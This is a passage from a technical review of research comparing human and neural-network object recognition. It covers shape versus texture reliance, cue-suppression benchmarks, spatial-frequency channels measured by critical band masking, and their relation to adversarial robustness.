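A network's apparent preference for texture also depends in large part on how the experimenter handles answers outside the experiment's categories. Suppose a network's top three answers to an image of a cat are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not among the categories. If the analyst discards "rabbit", "cat" moves up to first place and counts as correct. When all answers counted, the ImageNet-trained CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested had an average accuracy on the hybrid images of 4% for shape and 21% for texture. Applying the formula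 to these averages gives a shape bias of 16%. When only the experiment's categories counted, the averages were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

### Testing each cue by itself

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 source images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape. The other ten, such as strawberries, have a distinctive texture. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

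The score uses the network's full list of categories and looks at how high the right one ranks:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for image i. An image counts as 1 if the correct category is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.01 if it is hundredth. Sensitivity is calculated separately for shape and texture, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Reporting all three numbers distinguishes a network with sensitivities of 8% for shape and 2% for texture from one with 80% and 20%, since both have a shape preference of 80%.

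To validate the benchmark, the researchers compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They listed the training methods that should increase shape preference and checked whether each benchmark detected the increase. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training method had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

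| Training method | Expected effect on shape preference | p with cue conflict | p with REFINED-BIAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing or masking images | Increase | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Distorting texture | Increase | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Rewarding correct shape in conflicting images | Increase | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image) | Increase | 0.684 | 0.009 |
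| Adversarial training (on adversarial perturbations) | None | < 0.001 | 0.489 |

The REFINED-BIAS results match every expectation, but the researchers set those expectations. Adversarial training might make networks follow shape more, in which case the cue-conflict result would be correct. Some groups were also small, with only three networks each for contrastive learning and for rewarding correct shape.

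The choice of categories matters even more. When the researchers repeated the test with less distinctive categories, none of the four expected increases was significant, and adversarial training did show a significant effect (p = 0.006). They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. The original result therefore applies better to categories like hourglasses and strawberries than to ImageNet as a whole, where most categories are less clear-cut.

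Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, shows why it is useful to measure the two sensitivities separately. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Both sensitivities fell on REFINED-BIAS, so the networks were getting worse at using either cue. Judged by shape bias alone, they would have seemed to become more human-like.

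The versions of ResNet-50 that were more sensitive to shape tended to classify ordinary photographs more accurately, and so did the versions that were more sensitive to texture. A network can be more sensitive to one without becoming less sensitive to the other, although the shape-bias formula forces a trade-off between them.

However, each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so the images don't test which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. "Preference" here means only that the network recognises one cue better than the other. White lines on black are also close to the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had set aside as too unlike photographs. The ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, so the format did not prevent recognition, but it may account for part of that gap.

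### Removing a cue from photographs

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous, even if the network could recognize objects in ordinary photographs without it. They used cue suppression, which weakens one cue in photographs and measures how much accuracy drops.

They chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

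- A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, suppressed texture.
- Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppressed global shape, the arrangement of an object's parts.
- Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid suppressed local shape as well, since the smaller pieces cut through the parts themselves.
- Conversion to greyscale suppressed colour.

The researchers measured how these manipulations changed the images. The filter reduced two measures of fine detail to 55% and 49% of their original values, and two measures of edge structure to 74% and 86%. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left the measures of fine detail unchanged and reduced the edge measures to 21% and 15%.

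Twenty people took part. They saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. "Modern training" means longer training with more varied alterations of the training images.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
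| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| ViT | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of each image were shuffled. Each piece keeps its texture, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone would have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. They suggest that the cue-conflict experiment may have picked up this dependence, since the transferred textures contained pieces of outline.

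The first part of the argument is convincing as a case against reliance on texture alone, but the comparison between cues is weaker. Shuffling creates straight edges between unrelated pieces, which ordinary photographs do not contain, and a network may fail because of these edges as well as the missing shape. Modern training often includes images with rectangles cut out, which could make such edges familiar. The rise from 28% to 62% might therefore reflect practice with artificial edges more than a change in how the network uses shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

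The manipulations were also unequally severe. People lost 2% of their accuracy when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was suppressed. They found suppressed texture and suppressed global shape about equally easy, so comparing those two conditions is fairer. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with global shape suppressed. People were close to perfect in both conditions, so the two are only roughly matched in difficulty, but the comparison does not support a strong dependence on either texture or shape.

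Suppression needs no hybrid images, so it also works in fields where categories lack a recognizable shape like a cat's. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images, and compared them with networks for everyday photographs. To compare datasets with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that chance was 0 and performance on unaltered images was 1.

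Networks trained on everyday photographs lost the most performance when shape was suppressed. Removing colour caused a substantial drop for most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue or skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour to remove. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood-cell images but little for images of the retina or skin. Networks trained on aerial images lost the most when texture was suppressed, though colour mattered too. Fields and residential areas are easier to tell apart by surface pattern than by outline.

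These differences are evidence against texture bias being a fixed property of CNNs, because the architecture was the same throughout. They also affect which image properties a safety test should vary. A dermatology network that relies on colour could fail after a change of camera or lighting that a network for everyday photographs would tolerate. But relying on colour isn't necessarily a shortcut. Colour can be a real sign of disease, and a network that ignored it to be more "shape-based" might be less accurate.

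### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the unequal severity of the manipulations. A network may lose more accuracy when one cue is suppressed because it depends on that cue, or because the manipulation removed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. Measures of edges and fine detail cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, moving a photograph five pixels to the side sharply reduces the edge measures that Burgert and colleagues used, because these measures compare images point by point, but it does not make the object harder for people to recognise.

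Their solution is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder a manipulation makes it to separate the categories. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program divides each image into 21 overlapping and nested regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths) and measures the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations in each. The features are wavelets, which engineers designed by hand. No neural network is involved.
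2. Using only the unaltered photographs, a statistical method finds the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories. These combinations then stay fixed.
3. For each set of images, the program computes J = S_B / S_W. S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and S_W how widely the images in each category scatter around their own average. J is high when the categories form tight, distant clusters.
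4. The index compares the altered images with the originals:

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

For example, if J fell from 4 to 3, the SDI would be 0.25. An SDI of 0 means the manipulation left the categories as separable as before.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with a grid distortion, which smoothly warps the image. They varied the strength of both and plotted the accuracy of five CNNs against the SDI. Where the blur and distortion curves covered the same range of SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues interpreted this as stronger reliance on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

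Matching does not fully explain the reversal, because the manipulations also changed. Warping keeps neighbouring parts next to each other and creates no cuts. A network that depends on local shape, such as an eye next to an ear, may cope with bent parts but fail when a cut runs through them. When the researchers compared one representative strength of each manipulation, without matching, four of the five CNNs still lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Only EfficientNet showed the opposite pattern, with 75% and 73%. Most of the networks therefore seemed to rely more on texture even without the SDI.

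Blurring also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter does. At the same blur setting, Burgert and colleagues found that one of their edge measures fell to 58%, compared with 86% for the filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may come from softened outlines. Blurring removes high spatial frequencies in general, and other researchers have linked shape bias to the band of frequencies a network uses.

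The index matches manipulations by their effect on wavelet features, but networks and people may use quite different information. A manipulation could leave the wavelet clusters largely intact and still destroy what a network needs, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation between categories, but this does not test the choice of features. Also, with only 800 photographs and up to 512 dimensions, the method can find combinations that separate these particular photographs partly by chance, and the original J comes from the same photographs. Some of the measured "degradation" may be the loss of that accidental separation.

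An experimenter could match blur and distortion by human accuracy instead of using wavelets. People would identify images at many strengths of each manipulation, and the experimenter would compare the networks at the strengths where human accuracy falls to, say, 80%. This ordinary threshold measurement would make the two manipulations equally hard for people, though not necessarily equally informative to a network.

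Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks, photographs and features they used. Their comparison of architectures is less exposed to these problems because it tests CNNs and vision transformers on the same altered images. The transformers generally kept more accuracy, averaging 84% against the CNNs' 68% under the representative blur and 84% against 72% under the distortion. Their features also remained better predictors of activity in the human visual cortex, recorded in brain scans of eight people. The two groups of networks differed in training as well as architecture, so the experiment does not show that the transformer design caused these differences.

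### Whole shapes in three dimensions

Cutting a photograph into pieces tests how much a network relies on shape by destroying the shape. Other experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested what networks can do when an object's shape is intact but its usual surface is missing.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested cue conflict again, this time without style transfer. They rendered 100 3D models of objects in ten categories from 12 directions and covered them with 100 textures, giving 120,000 combinations. In one version, the texture followed the light and shadow on the object, and in the other it filled a flat silhouette. Both versions had a black background, so the texture appeared only on the object.

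Five networks had an average shape bias of 56% on silhouettes and 70% with shading. With shading, average shape accuracy rose from 35% to 46%, and the share of images classified by texture fell from 27% to 19%. Only the transformer Swin favoured texture on silhouettes, and no network did with shading. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 56% on silhouettes and 69% with shading, far above the 22% that Geirhos and colleagues measured on style-transfer images.

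The effect of stylised training also shrank. A ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and stylised ImageNet had a shape bias of 58% on silhouettes and 72% with shading, only two or three percentage points above the ordinary ResNet-50. The larger rise, from 22% to 81%, came from a network trained only on stylised images, so the two comparisons are not identical. Still, part of that rise may reflect experience with stylised images rather than a general shift towards shape.

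People were much better than the networks at naming the shape. The 125 participants identified 87% of the silhouettes and 92% of the shaded objects. They were told to report the shape and the networks were not, but this cannot explain the gap. Even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would average only about 61% on silhouettes.

People scored 95% from familiar angles with or without shading, but from unfamiliar angles, such as behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading at familiar angles (12 points) than at unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues suggest that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, which helps most when the outline is uninformative, while networks treat it as another surface pattern seen in training. The results fit this explanation,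 but people were already near the maximum at familiar angles, so they had little room to improve.

The researchers also retrained only the last layer of a ViT on images from this set, leaving its features unchanged. Its accuracy at naming shaded objects by shape rose from 62% to over 97%. They conclude that the features already contained the shape information and the network had given it too little weight. That is plausible, but the set contains only 100 objects, and the researchers split it into training and test sets by image, so a test image could show an object that also appeared in the training images with another texture or from another angle. Testing on new objects would be stricter. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) avoids retraining by using nearest-neighbour matching on 68,200 greyscale views of 200 objects.

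### Joining up a broken outline

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* uses fragmented objects to test contour integration, the joining of separate fragments into one contour. This requires an observer to relate distant parts of an image. The 50 people and 1,038 networks chose from 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3%. The number of fragments varied in nine steps, from the most that fit along the outline without overlapping down to 12% of that number. Half the participants saw short line segments that pointed along the outline, and the other half saw round dots, which have no direction.

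People named half the objects correctly with 35% of the fragments. The published curves imply that their accuracy rose from about 21% at the lowest fragment level to about 83% at the highest. Networks that answered through their existing ImageNet categories reached only about 15% at the highest level. Networks with a newly fitted linear readout started at about 25%, close to human accuracy, but reached only about 44%. People and most networks were close to perfect on complete outlines and photographs, so the difference appeared only at the graded fragment levels.

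Training data mattered far more than architecture. Across the networks with fitted readouts, the correlation between accuracy and the number of training images was 0.81. GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model from 2024, came close to human performance without any extra training. In the same study, small networks trained on fragmented objects showed a stronger shape bias on the cue-conflict images than a network trained on stylised images, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs was slightly lower.

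The paper attributes the better networks' success to an "integration bias", defined as accuracy with line segments minus accuracy with dots. People had such a bias, and networks with a larger one were more accurate overall. Part of this correlation follows from how the bias is defined, because a network that guesses on both kinds of image will have low accuracy and a bias of about zero. The training experiment gives better evidence that learning to join contours affects how a network weighs shape.

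In a later summary, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, the same team reaches a more sceptical conclusion (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). They write that the networks' ability to integrate contours seems independent of their general ability to recognise objects, and raise the possibility that the two are separate processes in people too. If so, a network that fails on fragments might still use shape in photographs, where outlines are complete, and only lack the ability to repair broken ones.

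An even broader comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University separately altered the global shape, internal parts and texture of pictures of objects such as cats, cars and corn on the cob. The team tested more than 200 networks, and all of them did worse than people when only global shape was left. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats classified as "crossword puzzle".

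A gap in all 200 networks is hard to attribute to a quirk of one design. Voss goes further and calls the problem structural, so that more data or larger models would not fix it. The comparison of existing networks can't establish that, and the same article gives training on large collections of ordinary images as the leading explanation, which would make the data part of the problem. The contour results also show large gains with more training images. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. In that study, networks trained on sequences of views, with information about the camera's movement, matched people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

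### What "relies on texture" can mean

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name. The results for ResNet-50 networks with standard ImageNet training illustrate this.

| Design | "Relies on texture" means that... | Result for ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict with style transfer | texture usually decides the answer when the two cues disagree | Texture decided 78% of the answers that matched either cue |
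| Cue conflict with rendered objects | the same, with the texture confined to the object | 44% for silhouettes, 31% with shading |
| REFINED-BIAS | the network reads texture alone better than contours alone | Texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference |
| Cue suppression | accuracy falls when surface detail is smoothed away | Kept 80%, compared with 83% and 28% for the two shape manipulations |
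| Suppression matched by SDI | accuracy falls more under blur than under an equally damaging distortion of shape | Less accuracy kept under blur |

All five results could be true of a single network. Suppose it has learned to recognise cats both by their fur and by their ears. When a photograph's fur is smoothed, the ears are enough, so a suppression test shows little reliance on texture. When elephant skin covers the whole image, the evidence for "elephant" may outweigh the ears, so a cue-conflict test shows a texture bias. The network has learned to add up evidence from both cues, and the outcome depends on how much of each the experimenter supplies.

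The designs therefore support different predictions. Predicting whether a network will cope with a smeared lens requires the suppression results. Cue conflict is more relevant to a bus wrapped in a printed advertisement, where a misleading surface covers an intact shape, but the results depend on the kind of conflict. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the style-transfer images but followed shape in most cases on the rendered objects, so the 22% figure can't be treated as a general property of the network.

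## Noise confined to one band of spatial frequencies

Critical band masking measures which spatial frequencies an observer uses for recognition. The experimenter adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and records how much recognition suffers. Textures such as fur, bark and woven cloth consist mostly of fine detail, which lies at high frequencies, while an object's overall form survives at lower ones. The frequencies a network uses might therefore explain its preference for texture. They might also explain its weakness to adversarial perturbations, which often have most of their power at high frequencies.

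### From tones to letters

The method comes from hearing research. In 1940 the physicist Harvey Fletcher published an experiment in which people listened for a pure tone in noise centred on the tone's frequency. Fletcher varied the width of the noise band, as Patterson (1995) describes in *The auditory filterbank*. Widening the band made the tone harder to hear only up to a certain width, the critical band. Carlyon (1995) gives the standard explanation in *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing*. The ear contains filters that each pass a limited range of frequencies. People detect a tone with the filter centred on it, so only noise that passes through that filter makes the tone harder to hear.

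Solomon and Pelli applied the same logic to vision in *The visual filter mediating letter identification* (1994). A letter contains a wide range of spatial frequencies, and naming it is more complex than detecting a grating (a pattern of stripes). Yet people identified letters through a single filter, or channel, identical to the one they used to detect gratings.

Young and Smithson (2014) report in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* that an ideal observer uses low frequencies that people ignore, so the letters themselves don't require such a narrow channel. The human channel is therefore itself a heuristic, because it leaves out relevant information.

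An experimenter could also filter frequencies out of the image instead of masking them with noise, but people respond differently to the two. Young and Smithson describe earlier work in which people kept using their usual channel when the noise fell inside it, but shifted to other frequencies when the experimenter filtered the letters. Masking is therefore probably better for finding which frequencies people use by habit, and filtering for finding which ones they can manage with.

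### The same test for people and networks

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave the masking test to 14 people and 76 trained networks, using 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. They converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20% of the original, which left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.

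The noise came in seven bands, each one octave wide (a doubling of frequency). The bands were centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That makes 29 conditions, since zero noise is the same in every band.

The participants worked online, had unlimited time and clicked on one of 16 category names. The networks gave probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each of the 16 broad ones and took the broad category with the highest average as the network's answer.

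The analysis turns these accuracies into a channel in four steps:

1. For each band, find the threshold, the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
2. Convert the threshold to a sensitivity score. A threshold of 0.02 scores 4, 0.04 scores 3, 0.08 scores 2 and 0.16 scores 1. If accuracy is still above 50% at the strongest noise, the score is 0.
3. Number the bands from 0 (coarsest) to 6 (finest) and fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, to the seven scores:

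f(x) = A exp[−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)]

4. Convert the height A, the position μ and the spread σ into three properties of the channel:

- centre frequency = 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image
- bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves
- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A − 4)

The bandwidth is the full width of the curve at half its height. The curve reaches half its height where (x − μ)² = 2σ² ln 2 = σ² ln 4, which is a distance of σ√(ln 4) on either side of the peak. The bandwidth is therefore 2σ√(ln 4) octaves, since one unit on the x-axis is one octave.

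For the averaged human data, the fit gave A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. The channel's centre is 1.75 × 2^4.50 = 39.6 cycles per image. Its bandwidth is 2 × 0.42 × 1.18, or about one octave, so it runs from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. For ResNet-50, the fit gave A = 3.51, μ = 4.49 and σ = 1.69. The centre is almost the same, at 39.3 cycles per image, but the bandwidth is 2 × 1.69 × 1.18, or about four octaves.

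Putting these values back into the formula gives the height of each curve in the seven bands:

| Noise band (cycles per image) | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A score of 2.4 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.06. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the band around 14 cycles per image should therefore push ResNet-50 below 50% correct, while people stay above it. A human tester would easily miss this failure, although the prediction holds only for grey, low-contrast images like those in the experiment.

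### How firm the widths are

The human curve is well above zero in only two of the seven bands, so its exact shape is uncertain. A curve with A = 2.83 and σ = 0.60 would also pass through 2.0 at 28 and 56 cycles per image, and would reach only 0.12 in the bands on either side. Its bandwidth would be 1.4 octaves. When the researchers fitted each person's data separately, the average bandwidth was 1.43 octaves.

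The peak sensitivity is even less reliable. The human peak falls between two measured bands, and people tolerated more than twice as much noise as ResNet-50 in both bands. Yet the peak sensitivity is 1.00 for people and 0.71 for the network, which suggests that people are more sensitive to noise at their peak.

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, re-analysed the data from the same 14 people. They fitted a model to the individual answers and defined the channel's edges as the frequencies where halving accuracy takes twice as much noise power as it does at the most sensitive frequency. This gave a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves and a centre of about 19 cycles per image, an octave below the earlier estimate. The band is narrow in both analyses, but its estimated location depends on the method.

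ResNet-50's four-octave width is partly an extrapolation. Its curve falls to half its height at about 10 and 156 cycles per image, but a 224-pixel image cannot hold horizontal or vertical stripes finer than 112 cycles. The networks' thresholds are also coarse. Each noise strength is double the one before, and each condition has only about 31 images, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points. ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-101 have exactly the same fitted values, which probably reflects the test's limited resolution more than a real similarity between the networks.

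These problems are too small to explain the whole difference between people and networks. Subramanian and colleagues describe the network channels as two to four times as wide as the human one. The narrowest network channel was 2.30 octaves wide, and the widest, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was 5.98. If the human channel were 1.5 octaves wide instead of one, ResNet-50's channel would still be more than two and a half times as wide.

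### Shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether the channel accounts for two known differences between people and networks. The first was shape bias, which is how often an observer classifies an image by its shape when shape and texture conflict. The channel's centre, width and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias across the 76 networks, and width alone explained 29%. Networks with narrower channels favoured shape more often, as people do.

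With 76 networks, three predictors would explain only about 4% of the variance by chance, so the relationship is not a chance result. Its cause is less clear, because the networks with the strongest shape bias were mainly vision transformers and scaled-up CNNs, which differ from ordinary CNNs in many ways besides their spatial-frequency channels.

Changing the frequencies in the input gives more direct evidence. Wolff and colleagues found that an OpenCLIP model's shape bias rose from 0.60 as they blurred the test images more. They used this to explain the near-human shape bias of Imagen, an image generator that can also classify, which other researchers had tentatively attributed to its training to generate images. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and doing the same to the OpenCLIP model's input was enough to raise its shape bias. The frequencies available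 to a network can therefore change its shape bias. However, blur may do this simply by making textures unrecognisable, and it removes only high frequencies, so the result doesn't show that a narrow channel makes a network use shape better.

The other difference was adversarial robustness, measured as the networks' accuracy on attacked images. The researchers used projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps to increase the network's error. After each step, the attack trims the total change so that no pixel changes by more than a set limit.

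Across all the networks, only peak sensitivity was significantly related to robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, which were trained on attacked images, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in robustness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group contained at most ten networks, all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. With ten data points, three unrelated predictors would explain a third of the variance on average by chance.

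The effect of adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow channel protects a network. Stronger adversarial training made networks more robust but also widened their channels, moving them further from the human one. If width alone determined robustness, this widening should have made the networks easier to fool. Among the other networks, those with narrower channels tended to be more robust. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might improve robustness, but say that further experiments are needed to establish whether the relationship is causal.

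Adversarial training may protect a network by some means other than widening the channel, and widen it only as a side effect. If so, a robust network with a narrow channel might be better still, because noise would disrupt recognition in fewer bands. A developer who used adversarial training to make a camera system safer could then get a system that resists computed attacks but is more easily disrupted by ordinary interference at certain frequencies.

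The widening may also come from how the researchers defined the threshold, which was 50% accuracy. Suppose one network gets 90% of the grey, low-contrast images right without noise and another gets 55%. Noise has to lower the first network's accuracy by 40 percentage points to reach the threshold, but the second's by only five. The second network will therefore seem sensitive in almost every band, making its channel look wide. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, and some of the most strongly trained ones scored below 50% before the researchers added any noise, which ruled them out of the test.

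Measuring accuracy relative to each network's noise-free score would correct for this. Subramanian and colleagues tried it on some of their networks and found similar channels. But *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) applied the correction to 48 ResNet-50s and found that the adversarially trained ones had some of the narrowest channels.

The relationship between channel width and robustness among the adversarially trained networks also depends on the strength of the attack. It appeared in the main analysis, which let each pixel change by up to 0.1, but disappeared with a more common limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. Subramanian and colleagues think, plausibly, that the weaker attack was too easy, since even light adversarial training was enough to resist it.

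### Training networks towards the human channel

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the causal claim by changing which frequencies networks rely on. They started with networks that an earlier study had trained both to classify images and to make their internal activity resemble brain scans of people looking at pictures. The scans used for each network came from one of seven regions along the ventral stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Networks trained with scans from regions further along the pathway resisted adversarial attacks better.

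To find out which frequencies a network relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked it and examined the perturbations that succeeded. The size of a perturbation is limited, so an attack should concentrate it at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The researchers calculated the share of each perturbation's power in each octave of spatial frequency and compared these shares with those for a network trained in the ordinary way.

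Among brain-aligned networks, the more robust ones had a larger share in the human channel (rank correlation 0.98). Shao and colleagues took the channel's range, 28 to 56 cycles per image, from the 2023 study. The correlation was also positive below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87), but negative at 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67) and at 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81).

The correlation of 0.98 is not decisive, because it comes from only ten networks, seven aligned with the brain and three controls. Robustness rose along the ventral stream, so any property that changed steadily in the same order would correlate almost perfectly with robustness, even if it were unrelated.

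The researchers therefore used phase scrambling to train new networks to rely on chosen frequencies. Any image is a sum of gratings, each with an amplitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its stripes fall. Edges appear where many gratings line up, so most of an image's recognisable structure depends on the phases. Phase scrambling shifts the stripes at random without changing their contrast, which turns a band of frequencies into something like noise with the same power as the original.

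To scramble some frequencies and spare others, Shao and colleagues gave each frequency a weight M between 0 and 1 and calculated its new phase as follows:

φ′ = angle of [M e^(iφ) + (1 − M) e^(iφᵣ)]

Here φ is the original phase and φᵣ a random one. Each exponential can be pictured as an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of its phase, and the formula takes the direction of the arrows' weighted sum. The phase is unchanged at M = 1 and fully random at M = 0. If the original phase is 0° and the random one is 90°, M = 0.5 gives 45° and M = 0.8 gives 14°. For the human channel, M followed the Gaussian that Subramanian and colleagues had fitted to the human data.

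The researchers replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with scrambled versions and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 50 ImageNet categories. They trained five networks per condition and tested them on unscrambled photographs, using attacks of seven strengths. Scrambling has an advantage over filtering because it keeps the unwanted frequencies in the image but makes them misleading, which teaches the network to ignore them. Filtering only removes them. When the researchers tried filtering, it changed the networks' frequency reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness.

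| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| Human channel | Lower, and lowest when half the images were altered |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies with a gradual cut-off that spared part of the human channel | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
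| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The manipulation shifted the networks' perturbations towards the intended band. But training towards the human channel made the networks easier to fool, and adding low frequencies did not reverse this effect. The last two rows show that information in the human channel helps robustness somewhat, but less than information at the lowest frequencies.

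Relying more on low frequencies made networks a little more robust, but not enough to explain the robustness of the brain-aligned networks. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained another set of networks with nearly the same procedure as the brain-aligned ones. One network's reliance on low frequencies exceeded the baseline by about twice as much as the brain-aligned networks' did, yet it was no more robust than any of them. Another network's increase was up to four times theirs, but it was only as robust as the network aligned with the sixth of the seven regions, whose own reliance on low frequencies had barely increased. If low-frequency reliance were the main source of the protection, networks with larger increases should have been more robust.

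Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. They suggest that the protection may come from how these networks represent images internally, with each category packed more tightly and easier to separate from the rest. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that a measurement can track robustness almost perfectly in one group of networks without causing it.

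A network's frequency profile can still help predict its robustness. Someone choosing among the ten networks in the correlation could have picked a robust one from its profile alone. The profile stops predicting robustness once a developer trains a network to have it, because the training can produce the profile without whatever protected the original networks. Even without deliberate training, the relationship may not hold for other kinds of network, as the opposite trends in the 2023 masking data suggest.

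### Two measures of frequency reliance

The intervention does not show whether a narrow channel in the masking sense would help, because Shao and colleagues measured reliance from adversarial perturbations. Masking experiments add random noise, often strong enough to be obvious, and measure how much of it a network tolerates in each band. An adversarial perturbation is tiny and computed for one image and one network. It shows which bands make the network easiest to fool, and these are not necessarily the bands that provide most of the information it uses on ordinary photographs.

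Another difference between the two measures is that the shares of perturbation power always add up to 100%. If a network's share rises in one band, it must fall elsewhere, even if the network's sensitivity in the other bands hasn't changed. Masking thresholds aren't constrained this way, so they can show a network becoming more sensitive in every band at once. A larger share at 28 to 56 cycles per image therefore doesn't mean that the network's masking channel became narrower or more like a human's.

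Shao and colleagues may also have targeted the wrong band. If the 2026 re-analysis is correct, the human channel runs from about 11 to 32 cycles per image and barely overlaps with the band they used. Nobody has tried changing the target band, and doing so might not support the hypothesis, since greater reliance on 7 to 14 cycles per image was associated with lower robustness in the brain-aligned networks.

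Shao and colleagues also suggest that a network with narrow frequency tuning built into its design might behave differently. They changed the training images, which biases the whole network, while frequency tuning in the brain varies from neuron to neuron and may depend on how the visual system is built.

A simple next step would be to run critical band masking on the networks that Shao and colleagues trained. If those trained towards the human channel had narrow masking channels, their poor robustness would be strong evidence against the original idea. If their channels were still several octaves wide, the idea would remain untested.

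## Graded image distortions and the errors people and networks share

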